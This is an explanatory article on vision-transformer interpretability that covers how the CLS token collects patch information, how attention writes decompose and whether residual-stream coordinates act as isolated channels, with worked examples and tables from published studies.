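# How the CLS token gathers information in vision transformers, and whether residual-stream coordinates are isolated channels

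## The CLS token, the residual stream and three meanings of "isolated"

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, much as a language model processes text as a sequence of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture developed for machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. Each square, or patch, becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and the network updates all the vectors together, layer after layer. The sequence also includes the CLS token (short for "class"), a vector that corresponds to no part of the image. It starts out identical for every image, but in the standard design the final classifier reads only this vector. The idea comes from the language model BERT.

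Information from the patches must therefore reach the CLS token to affect the answer. The first question is how it gets there, at what depth, and through which other tokens. The second is how the token's vector stores it. In a common mid-sized model, the vector has 768 coordinates. Each could be a separate channel that holds its own content undisturbed while the network runs. Or content could lie along directions that combine several coordinates, in which case a single coordinate would mean little on its own.

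Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) point out in *The Signs Were Always There* that one reason to read a model's internal states is to monitor it for dangerous behaviour. If coordinates were isolated, an inspector could read a network number by number and switch one thing off without side effects. Otherwise, the inspector has to find the right directions first, and editing one coordinate may change other content unintentionally.

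### From an image to a class label

ViT-Base/16 is a version of the smallest of the three model sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, and has 86 million parameters. The 16 is the side of a patch in pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into the 768 coordinates of a patch token. (The two numbers match by coincidence; the next larger model has 1,024 coordinates.) The model then puts the CLS token in front, making 197 vectors, and adds a learned position vector to each, because the patch tokens otherwise contain no information about where the patches were in the image.

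Twelve blocks follow, all of the same build: an attention layer, then an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network). Write $\mathbf{z}_\ell$ for the table of all 197 vectors after block $\ell$, MSA for the attention layer and LN for a normalising step that comes before each layer. The block makes two updates:

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$$

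$$\mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives instead of replacing them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls a token's running vector its residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. For the CLS token of ViT-Base/16, that means one starting vector plus 24 additions. The paper analyses language models, but vision transformers have the same additive structure. What a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative. Blocks of this kind are called "pre-norm" because they normalise on the side branch, before each layer, and leave the stream itself unchanged.

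Attention uses twelve heads in parallel. From each token's normalised vector, a head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update the CLS token, the head takes the dot product of the CLS query with each of the 197 keys, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then outputs the weighted average of the 197 value vectors. A final learned matrix maps the twelve outputs (12 × 64 = 768 numbers) back into the residual stream. The patch tokens receive their updates in the same way and at the same time, from each other and from the CLS token.

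The MLP layer expands each token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result back to 768. It processes each token separately, so only attention moves content between tokens. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) bases its experimental design on this fact. Without attention, the CLS token would end up as the same vector for every photograph, and the classifier could do no better than guess.

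Murphy could still measure how well a vision transformer works without attention, because the model tested does not use a CLS token to collect information from the patches. It averages the patch tokens after the last block and classifies the average. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a small model of this type reached 69.2 per cent accuracy with the attention layers removed and 78.2 per cent with them in place. A good deal of recognition therefore needs no exchange of information between patches.

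Averaging the patch tokens is a common alternative to using a CLS token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first found that averaging performed very badly, but they traced the whole difference to the learning rate. With a suitable rate for each, the two designs worked about equally well. They kept the CLS token to stay close to the original text model. Results about how a CLS token gathers information do not necessarily carry over to models that average, where the training objective acts directly on every patch token.

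### What LayerNorm does to the coordinates

The normalising step is LayerNorm. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formula

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{\mathbf{z}-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of one token's own coordinates. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ supply one gain and one offset per coordinate, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. In geometric terms, subtracting the mean removes whatever part of the vector points along (1, 1, …, 1), and dividing by $\sigma$ brings every vector to the same length, about 27.7 when there are 768 coordinates. The gains and offsets come after that.

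Elhage and colleagues set LayerNorm aside in their analysis because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. That scaling is relevant to isolation because it depends on all the coordinates and applies to all of them. Suppose the coordinates of a token have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. Raising one of them from 1 to 2 changes $\sigma$ by about 0.2 per cent. Raising it to 100 increases $\sigma$ to about 3.7, and the next layer then receives every other coordinate at roughly a quarter of its former size. LayerNorm therefore couples the coordinates before any learned weight is applied, though the effect is only noticeable when some value is very large.

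### Coordinates and directions

A coordinate is one of the 768 numbers. A direction is a unit vector in the same space, usually a mixture of many coordinates. The dot product of a vector with a direction gives the vector's component along that direction. Each coordinate axis is also a direction, one that involves only a single coordinate.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a network represents fur along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and wheels along (1, −1)/√2. An image with fur at strength 3 and wheels at strength 1 gives the vector (2.83, 1.41). Up to a constant, the first coordinate is the sum of the two strengths and the second is their difference, so the fur strength can't be read from either coordinate alone. The dot products with the fur and wheel directions recover the strengths exactly, as 3 and 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the fur reading from 3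 to 1 and the wheel reading from 1 to −1, so a single edit damages both features.

The two features in this example fit in two dimensions, with their directions at right angles. The online essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda for this case, in which the features have a clean set of axes that differs from the standard one. Superposition is a separate situation, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions must then overlap, and each reading picks up some error from the other features, called interference. Mixed-looking coordinates are therefore not enough to show superposition.

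*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a representation as linear when each feature has its own direction and the vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) adopts this picture for the residual stream of vision transformers. *Toy Models of Superposition* also uses a thought experiment about word embeddings to show why these directions need not match the coordinates. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that come next, we get an identical model with completely different coordinates. Where this is possible, the basis is not privileged, meaning that the coordinates have no special standing. A function that acts on each number separately, as inside the MLP, breaks this symmetry and makes the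 basis privileged, but it does not guarantee that features will line up with the coordinates.

### Probes and ablations

Researchers have two basic ways of finding out what a vector holds. One is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal vectors of a network that has finished training. In a typical case, *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) probes a network trained only to tell individual animals apart. The paper averages all the token vectors at a given layer, fits a direction that separates images with a certain biological trait from images without it, and scores that direction on held-out images by AUROC. This score is the chance that a random image with the trait gets a higher reading than a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

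Probes at successive layers show how the decodable content of a token changes with depth. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports probe results for CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model trained on images paired with captions. The CLS token scores below the average ordinary patch token in the middle layers and above it in the final layers. However, a probe only shows that content can be decoded, and the network may never use that content.

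Ablation tests whether a model uses an activation by replacing it with zero, an average or the value from another image, and observing the output. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) set the attention weights of one head at a time to zero and recorded how far the probability of the correct class dropped. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph replaced what a single late head delivers to the CLS token, and the model's prediction changed from tabby cat to Border collie. Joseph leaves open whether that head plays the same part in other images.

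A large effect from an ablation is good evidence that the network uses what was removed, at least when the replacement value is plausible. A small effect is harder to interpret because, as Li and colleagues warn, later heads may compensate for a missing one. Probes and ablations can also disagree. In *Lab Note* (2026), the label gradually becomes easier to decode from the CLS token with depth, yet swapping CLS tokens between images does no harm until the last layers.

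### Three claims about isolation

The claim that residual-stream coordinates are isolated channels can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The statistical claim is that coordinates share little information, so knowing one hardly helps to predict another. The usual measure is mutual information, in bits. Nalagatla and colleagues measured it between the signs of pairs of coordinates in two vision transformers and an audio model, and found only 0.001 to 0.002 bits per pair. For comparison, a sign that is positive half the time carries one bit. Low values for pairs don't rule out dependence among larger groups, because three coordinates can be independent in pairs while any two of them together determine the third.

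The functional claim is that one can read a feature from coordinates taken one at a time. Each coordinate contributes a separate vote, and the reader adds up the votes without considering combinations of coordinates. The feature may still be spread over dozens of coordinates. Nalagatla and colleagues make this claim, and they state explicitly that they do not assert strict statistical independence.

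The causal claim is that intervening on one coordinate leaves the content of the others intact through the later blocks. Whether this is true depends on what those blocks compute, so passive measurements at a single layer cannot establish it.

A network with two coordinates shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Coordinate 1 is +1 if the object in the image is bright and −1 if it is dark. Coordinate 2 does the same for the background. All four combinations are equally common. In the next block, the MLP reads both coordinates and adds to coordinate 2 the amount needed to make it the product of the two. Coordinate 2 then holds a useful new feature, which is whether the object blends into its background.

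| Object | Background | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 before the block | Coordinate 2 after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | +1 | +1 | +1 (blends in) |
| bright | dark | +1 | −1 | −1 (stands out) |
| dark | bright | −1 | +1 | −1 (stands out) |
| dark | dark | −1 | −1 | +1 (blends in) |

The statistical claim holds exactly before and after the block, because the two coordinates share zero bits of information. The functional claim also holds at both points, because each coordinate's feature can be read without the other coordinate. But if we take an image of a bright object on a bright background and flip only coordinate 1 to −1 before the block, coordinate 2 comes out as −1 instead of +1. Its content changes from "blends in" to "stands out".

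This seems to be ordinary computation, and a network in which no coordinate ever affected another would probably be useless. Taken strictly, the causal claim fails for any network that combines two coordinates into something new. It is therefore worth testing as a matter of degree, by measuring how far an edit spreads, how large its effect is, and whether it reaches content unrelated to the edited feature.

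Even then, if an edit to one coordinate leaves the rest unharmed, the coordinate might be isolated, but later layers might equally have repaired the damage. In language models, Nalagatla and colleagues found that flipping the signs that mark a concept had an effect only when they flipped several hundred coordinates together. They also found that flips made well before the output had little effect, because the layers in between rebuilt the original signs from earlier context.

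## What attention writes into the CLS token

Researchers call whatever a layer adds to a residual stream its "write". For given attention weights, attention's write to the CLS token is exactly the sum of one vector for each pair of a head and a source token. Each vector shows what that head added from that token.

### One update, term by term

Each head in ViT-Base/16 outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which it computes with its value matrix $W_V^h$. The output matrix then acts on the averages of all twelve heads laid end to end, so it might seem to mix them beyond separation. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, show that it doesn't. The output matrix splits into twelve slices, one per head. Multiplying each head's average by its own slice $W_O^h$ and adding up the products gives the same result as the full multiplication. Since matrices also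 distribute over weighted averages, we can transform every token first and average afterwards. With $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$, the write to the CLS token becomes

$$[\mathrm{MSA}]_{\mathrm{cls}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{i=0}^{196} a_i^h\, W_{OV}^h\, \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_i)$$

Here $a_i^h$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to token $i$ in head $h$, and token 0 is the CLS token itself. The constant $\mathbf{b}$ collects the biases. It includes the value biases because each head's weights sum to one, so the head adds its value bias in full whatever the individual weights are. Each block therefore adds 12 × 197 = 2,364 vectors to the CLS token, plus $\mathbf{b}$, which is the same for every image.

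### Why attention maps mislead

Each term is the product of an attention weight and a transformed vector. An attention map, the usual way to visualize what a vision transformer attends to, shows only the weight.

Suppose a head gives patch A a weight of 0.1 and patch B a weight of 0.3, and their transformed vectors have norms (lengths) of 10 and 1. Patch A then adds a vector of length 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the CLS token, and patch B adds one of length 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. A's contribution is more than three times as long as B's, even though B is three times as bright on the attention map. The effect on a class score also depends on direction, because each added vector contributes its dot product with that class's direction. If A's vector is at right angles to the classifier's direction for "dog" and B's vector points along it, only B raises the "dog" score.

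*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the comparison of lengths for the language model BERT. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors of separators tend to be short where the weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the products stay small. They read this as a way for a head to do nothing when it has nothing to collect, since its softmax weights must still sum to one.

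*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measures the same effect for "sinks", tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention, in models that process images and text together. In most of the model families with sinks, these tokens took between 29 and 77 per cent of the attention that fell on the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changed the vector's direction. Gemma-4 was an exception. In its layers that attend only to a nearby stretch of the sequence, the sinks had transformed vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction drastically. A token that draws high attention may therefore contribute almost nothing to the write or most of it, and the attention map alone doesn't show which.

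### Adding up the blocks

The final CLS vector is the starting vector plus the writes of all attention and MLP layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, turned this into a method for vision transformers. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get vectors pointing in similar directions. It can classify a photograph without training on the classes in question, by comparing the image vector with the vectors of sentences such as "A photo of a Chihuahua". A learned matrix $P$ maps the final CLS vector into the space that images and texts share. Leaving out LayerNorm for the moment, the image vector is

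$$P\mathbf{z}_{\mathrm{cls}}^{0} + \sum_{\ell} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{\ell} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}]_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

Each attention write can be split further by head and token, as above. The pieces are called direct contributions because they include only what a component adds to the CLS token itself.

To see which pieces matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over the ImageNet validation set, which removes the variation between images and keeps the constant part. They did this for the MLP terms, for the terms in which the CLS token attends to itself, and for both together. The table gives the resulting ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for three CLIP models of increasing size.

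| Model | Unaltered | MLP terms averaged | CLS-to-itself terms averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

The losses are at most about three points. Averaging the attention writes of all blocks except the last four also made little difference, but averaging those of the last four reduced accuracy drastically. So almost all the image-specific information in the final vector arrives late, as transformed copies of patch tokens. This fits *Lab Note*, where swapping CLS tokens mattered only in the last layers.

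CLIP is also useful for this kind of analysis because each contribution lies in the same space as sentence vectors, so it can be described in words. Gandelsman and colleagues collected 3,498 short image descriptions from ChatGPT. For each head, their algorithm picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variance in the head's contributions, removes that direction from the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. For one head in the second-to-last block of ViT-L, the first picks were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads yielded mostly colours, numbers of objects or places, but many had no evident theme. With sixty descriptions per head and every other term replaced by its average, accuracy was 72.77 per cent, down from 75.25 per cent.

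Gandelsman and colleagues used Waterbirds to test whether their labels predict what a head does. This dataset shows water birds and land birds against either kind of scenery, so a model that relies on the background gets the mismatched birds wrong. They replaced the contributions of the heads they had labelled as location heads with their averages. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent, while removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7 per cent in the best of five attempts. The largest model gained only six points.

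Summing over heads and blocks instead, while keeping the tokens apart, gives a map of where in the image the match with a sentence comes from. This allows a direct comparison with attention maps. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, the contribution map reached a mean intersection-over-union of 54.5, against 43.8 for raw attention. (The measure divides the overlap between predicted and true regions by their combined area, so 100 would be perfect.)

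### What the direct sum leaves out

The term for a patch token in a late block can include content from other parts of the image, so it is not the contribution of that square alone. By the eleventh block, the token has been through ten rounds of attention. If a token on a dog's ear picked up content from the grass in block 3, and the CLS token attends to the ear token in block 11, the ear token's term includes content from the grass.

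The direct sum can hide a large contribution from the MLP layers, which add little to the CLS token themselves but supply much of the content that late attention delivers to it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced this contribution through individual neurons, the numbers in an MLP's wide middle layer. When a neuron is active at a patch, it adds a fixed vector to that patch token, and later attention heads carry a transformed version of this vector to the CLS token. The sum over all later heads and all tokens is the neuron's second-order effect. In a 12-layer CLIP model, replacing this effect with its average for every neuron in layer 9 reduced accuracy to 29.6 per cent.

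The same experiment shows why switching neurons off is no substitute. When Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the activations of the layer 9 neurons and let the rest of the network respond, accuracy stayed higher, at 52.3 per cent, even though this intervention blocks more routes. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the change.

Deleting a term from the sum also differs from deleting the token. In the example above, removing patch B from the sequence would redistribute its weight of 0.3 among the remaining tokens. If their weights kept the same proportions, patch A's would rise from 0.1 to about 0.14, and its contribution would grow by more than 40 per cent. The decomposition treats the attention weights as fixed, but each weight depends on every token through the softmax.

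LayerNorm causes a similar problem at the end of the network, where many CLIP implementations normalise the CLS vector before applying $P$. Gandelsman and colleagues handle this by running the image through the network, recording the mean and standard deviation, and treating them as constants. The sum is then still exact for that image, but we can't use it to predict what would happen without one of the terms, because the standard deviation depends on all of them. Suppose the final vector is the sum of two writes at right angles, of lengths 8 and 6, each with coordinates that average zero. Its length is 10. With 768 coordinates and no learned gains, LayerNorm scales the vector to a length of 27.7, and the two writes to 22.2 and 16.6. If we delete the larger write, LayerNorm scales the smaller one to 27.7 instead, which increases its contribution by two-thirds.

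### Networks with restricted writes

Jeanneret and colleagues built a network that avoids these gaps. They removed all attention between patch tokens, so that attention updates only the CLS token, and let the CLS token skip the MLP layers. The final CLS vector is then a weighted sum of vectors that each depend only on a local part of the image, though the attention weights still depend on what the CLS token has collected. Their base-sized model reached 75.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.6 per cent for DeiT3-B, a conventional vision transformer. That model also averaged neighbouring patch tokens between some steps; without the averaging, accuracy was 71.5 per cent. Part of the difference from DeiT3-B may come from training, since the restricted models were still improving with longer runs. But the difference is large enough to suggest that exchange between patches, which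 the direct sum can't trace, improves accuracy.

Murphy restricted the writes by degrees in the small model without a CLS token described earlier. The write from each of the 36 heads passes through a noisy channel before it reaches the residual stream. An encoder turns the write into a Gaussian distribution, the channel draws a sample from it, and a decoder turns the sample back into a write. The training objective includes a penalty, weighted by a factor β, for how far this distribution departs from a fixed standard Gaussian. The size of that departure is an upper limit on the information that gets through.

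About one nat (1.44 bits) of communication for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two points above the model without attention, and one nat per patch added roughly two more. At the highest penalty on communication, β = 10, only one head, in the last block, remained in use, and 99 per cent of patches received less than half a nat from it. Murphy suspected that this head marks patches whose pattern recurs elsewhere in the image, and tested this by pasting copies of a patch into 4, 16 or 64 other places. The head's message shifted further with each increase in the number of copies. All three training runs at β = 10 produced such a head. Four heads were active at β = 4, fourteen at β = 1, and all 36 at β = 0.01.

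Murphy's classifier gets local evidence directly from the patch tokens and needs attention only to supply context, so these numbers can't be used to determine how much a CLS token has to receive. The method of penalizing writes during training does carry over, and it leaves few enough active heads to test each one by experiment.

### Reading local content from the writes

If late heads assemble the image vector from patch tokens, the individual terms should say what is in each place. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, tested this on two CLIP models without any further training. For patch $i$ in block $\ell$ they compute

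$$C_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h} P\, a_i^{\ell,h}\, W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_i^{\ell})$$

which is the patch's part of the write to the CLS token, mapped into the space shared with text. They compared it with the usual alternative of mapping the final patch token into that space.

Liu and colleagues ran their tests on photographs from the COCO dataset with boxes drawn around the objects. In the first test, they averaged the features inside a box and checked whether the nearest category name was the right one. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the final patch tokens gave the right name in 11.3 per cent of cases and the contributions from the last block in 43.1 per cent. In the second, they found the patch that best matched the object's name and checked whether it lay inside the box. It did in 19.9 per cent of cases for the final patch tokens and 65.7 per cent for the last block's contributions. The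 gaps were even bigger for the larger ViT-L/14. The attention weights seem to matter a good deal, because without them the last block's value vectors scored only 8.4 per cent on the first test and 21.8 per cent on the second for ViT-B/16. The weights determine how much each patch counts and in what proportion the heads' outputs combine.

Liu and colleagues also looked for where the patch tokens lose this content. In the last block of ViT-B/16, the update that attention computes for the patch tokens identified 35.7 per cent of the boxes correctly, but the figure fell to 15.1 per cent once the network had added that update to the patches' residual streams. Removing the differences between patches from the MLP's output hardly changed the final score, so the MLP is not the main cause. The content may still be present after the addition, but what was already in the patch stream may obscure it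 when the sum is read with a matrix trained for the CLS token.

For segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, the advantage is smaller. Over five benchmarks, labelling each patch by its contribution reached an average intersection-over-union of 25.6, against 11.9 for final patch tokens. But a plain readout of the last block's value vectors, which had done badly on the COCO boxes, scored 26.3. TraceCLIP therefore uses the contributions only to estimate the boundaries between objects. It then averages value vectors over similar patches while discouraging averaging across those boundaries. This scored 39.8, compared with 37.5 for the same averaging without boundaries and 38.2 for the best earlier method that needs no training. The contributions hold local content, but most of the segmentation result comes from similarity between patches.

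### Must patch tokens be readable at all?

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) argue in *The Explainability Illusion* that there was never a reason to expect good scores from the final patch tokens, although several papers have proposed ways to repair them. They study the common practice of applying the classifier to each patch token, even though it saw only the CLS token in training. The patches on an elephant should score higher for "elephant" than the background does. This was true of 98.4 per cent of images in a standard supervised ViT-B/16, but only 2.0 per cent in CLIP-B/16. Supervised training doesn't guarantee the pattern, since the figure for DeiT-S/16, another accurate classifier, was 1.4 per cent.

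Schaffer and colleagues built a one-block transformer for a problem they could solve exactly, to show that good classification does not require readable patches. Each image is a row of $N$ numbers. One number, at a random position, is the object and comes from a distribution that depends on its class; the rest are background noise. For each class, the best possible classifier computes the evidence at every position, sums it over positions, takes the logarithm and adds a constant specific to that class.

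The transformer does the same. Each patch token has one coordinate per class, which holds the evidence $e_n$ from position $n$, plus one coordinate that always equals 1. The CLS token starts with zeros in all the class coordinates. The queries and keys use only the constant coordinate, so each token attends equally to all $N+1$ tokens. The value matrix is $(N+1)\alpha$ times the identity, where $\alpha$ is a number that one can choose. Attention thus adds $\alpha v$ to every token, where $v$ is the sum of the evidence over all positions. For a given class,

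- the CLS token ends up with $\alpha v$;
- patch token $n$ ends up with $e_n + \alpha v$.

The classifier divides by $\alpha$ before it takes the logarithm. For the CLS token the result is $\log v$ whatever $\alpha$ was, but for a patch it is $\log(e_n/\alpha + v)$, which does depend on $\alpha$. Take three positions with evidence of 8 at the object and 1 at each background position, so that $v = 10$. Leaving out the class constant, the scores for the correct class are:

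| $\alpha$ | CLS token | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 2.40 |
| −1 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.30 |

The first network has a readable map, the second an inverted one and the third an almost blank one, but all three classify equally well. Schaffer and colleagues prove more generally that, on average over images, the object scores higher for every positive $\alpha$ and lower for every $\alpha \leq -1$, and that the difference vanishes in every image as $|\alpha|$ grows. The CLS scores are identical in every version, so a training loss that depends only on them can't favour any one version.

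The proof covers only a single block with uniform attention, and its classifier includes a logarithm that real classifiers lack. With a linear classifier, the decisions and the three patterns stay the same, but the probabilities are no longer exact. The proof also doesn't predict which pattern a real model will show. In experiments with small 12-layer transformers on synthetic images, Schaffer and colleagues found that the data affected how likely each pattern was, and that the same set-up could produce different patterns from different random starting points.

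The theorem still allows the patch tokens to contain evidence. In the toy network, subtracting one patch token from another cancels $\alpha v$ and leaves exactly the difference in evidence, for any $\alpha$. But reading a patch token as if it were a CLS token fails. Reading the direct contributions works because patch $n$ writes $\alpha e_n$ into the CLS token and the classifier divides by $\alpha$, which recovers $e_n$. The object therefore stands out in all three networks. TraceCLIP found the same contrast in real CLIP models. The object's name matched the final patch tokens slightly better outside the box than inside it, but it matched the contributions clearly better inside.

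## Whether the CLS token fills up gradually or only in the last blocks

In CLIP, almost everything image-specific in the final CLS vector comes from the last four blocks, but linear probes can partly predict the class from the CLS token much earlier. Researchers interpret results like these in two ways. One view is that the CLS token collects evidence about the class block by block. The other is that the patch tokens do nearly all the processing and the CLS token gathers the result at the end. The main studies behind both views date from 2021 to 2023. More recent experiments have tested whether the network uses the information the CLS token holds in the early and middle blocks, which is where the two views disagree.

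### The case for gradual build-up

The last step of a classifier multiplies the final CLS vector by a matrix $E$ with one row per class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, treat each row as the pattern that the network has learned for that class. Since a token has the same number of coordinates at every depth, the same matrix also works on tokens that are only partway through the network. For token $i$ after block $\ell$, the class scores are

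$$\mathbf{p}_i^\ell = E\,\mathbf{z}_i^\ell$$

The method comes from research on language models, where it is known as the logit lens. Vilas and colleagues turn the scores into a measure they call identifiability:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of classes that score higher than the correct one}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

A value of 1 means the correct class comes first, and random guessing would give about 0.5. With 1,000 classes, a value of 0.95 means fifty wrong classes score higher.

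Vilas and colleagues applied this to seven vision transformers, using five photographs of each class. Mean identifiability rose over the blocks in every model, for both the CLS token and the patch tokens. In the last block of ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches of 32 by 32 pixels, 60.7 per cent of patch tokens ranked the correct class first. According to the appendix to *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, 95.6 per cent of images had at least one such token, although the model classified only 81.7 per cent correctly. Each image has dozens of patches, any of which could rank the correct class first by chance, but the figure was still well above that of a network with random weights.

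Linear probes, trained separately for each layer, show a similar rise in the five pretrained models of *Lab Note*.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) offers a recent argument for gradual build-up. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate model that imitates the MLP layers of a network. It describes each token's state at each block with a few active features from a large learned set, then rebuilds an MLP layer's output as a sum of contributions from the features at that block and all earlier ones. In CLIP, the output for a patch token came mostly from features at the same block, while the output for the CLS token came from features across the whole depth of the network. Several early blocks contributed at least as much to the CLS output as the last one.

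To check that these contributions matter, Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the largest one from the CLS token's final MLP output. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 80.5 to 74.9 per cent, while keeping only the four largest contributions preserved accuracy. This is weaker evidence for accumulation than it may seem. The real MLP layer takes only the token's current state as input, so a large contribution from block 2 means that the state at block 2 helps to predict the output, but the content may not have come from that block. The score also includes whatever is the same for every image, which early blocks could predict without any information from the image. The method also leaves out attention, the only route by which image content enters the CLS token.

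### Why the choice of measure matters

Identifiability and accuracy can give opposite impressions of the same process. Suppose the scores of 999 wrong classes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score of the correct class rises one unit at a time.

| Score of the correct class | Identifiability | Chance that it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | about 0% |
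| 1 | 0.84 | about 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | about 0% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 26% |
| 4 | 1.000 | 97% |

The evidence grows at a constant rate, but identifiability rises mostly in the first two steps and accuracy mostly in the last two. To rank first, a class has to outscore every other class, including the few that happen to score very high.

Real models show the same gap. In *Lab Note*, the final classifier was right only about 10 per cent of the time when applied to the CLS token at layer 5 of a supervised ViT-B/16, although identifiability had already reached about 95 per cent. Much of the apparent conflict between a gradual and a sudden rise therefore comes from using different measures.

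Another part of the late jump in accuracy comes from a change in format. In the middle of that network, probes trained separately for each layer did much better than the final classifier. The label was already present in the CLS token, but along directions that the final classifier does not use. A late jump in the final classifier's accuracy can therefore mean that the last blocks rotate existing content into the directions it uses, so the jump does not prove that the content has only just arrived.

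*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) studies a network that applies the same block repeatedly. When the network was stopped early, its accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply. In the best head, the CLS token's point of highest attention fell on the object most often around the middle of the process, and less often later, while accuracy was still improving. The CLS token thus attends to the object well before the classifier can identify it. Stopping early does not test whether a probe fitted to the middle steps could have identified the object.

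### The case for late readout

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, removed the CLS token from the first eleven of the twelve blocks in a trained ViT-B/16, so the patch tokens there attended only to each other. For the last block, they inserted a CLS token computed by running the network without any patches, so it was identical for every image. They did no retraining. In a second experiment, they left the network intact and applied its classifier to single patch tokens from the last block instead of the CLS token. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores.

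| Set-up | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 84.20 | 97.16 |
| CLS token only in the last block | 78.61 | 94.18 |
| Classifier on one patch token, average over positions | 75.75 | 90.99 |
| Classifier on one patch token, best position | 80.16 | 95.65 |

A CLS token that holds no image information can therefore gather enough in one block to reach 93 per cent of the network's normal accuracy. Ghiasi and colleagues concluded that the CLS token plays a minor part until the last block, which works much like averaging and spreads global information to all tokens at once. The patch results support this for the model tested. Other models may give different results, because training on the CLS token alone does not determine whether patch tokens are readable.

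The remaining loss of 5.6 points may mean that the earlier CLS content was useful. But the loss could also arise because the intervention gave the last block inputs unlike those in training, with an unfamiliar CLS token and patch tokens that had developed without one. The missing CLS token probably had little effect on the patch tokens. When Vilas and colleagues stopped the patch tokens of ViT-B/32 from attending to the CLS token, the share of patch tokens that identified the correct class did not change. When they stopped the patch tokens from attending to each other, that share fell from 60.7 to 0.12 per cent.

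In *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021), Touvron, Cord and colleagues had already designed an architecture in which the CLS token gathers information only in the last layers. They argued that an ordinary vision transformer must use the same weights for two conflicting jobs: guiding attention between patches and summarising the image for the classifier. As a first test, they trained a small 12-block model several times, inserting the CLS token at different depths.

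| Blocks before the CLS token enters | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard design) | 79.9 |
| 2, 4 or 8 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 80.5 |
| 11 | 80.3 |
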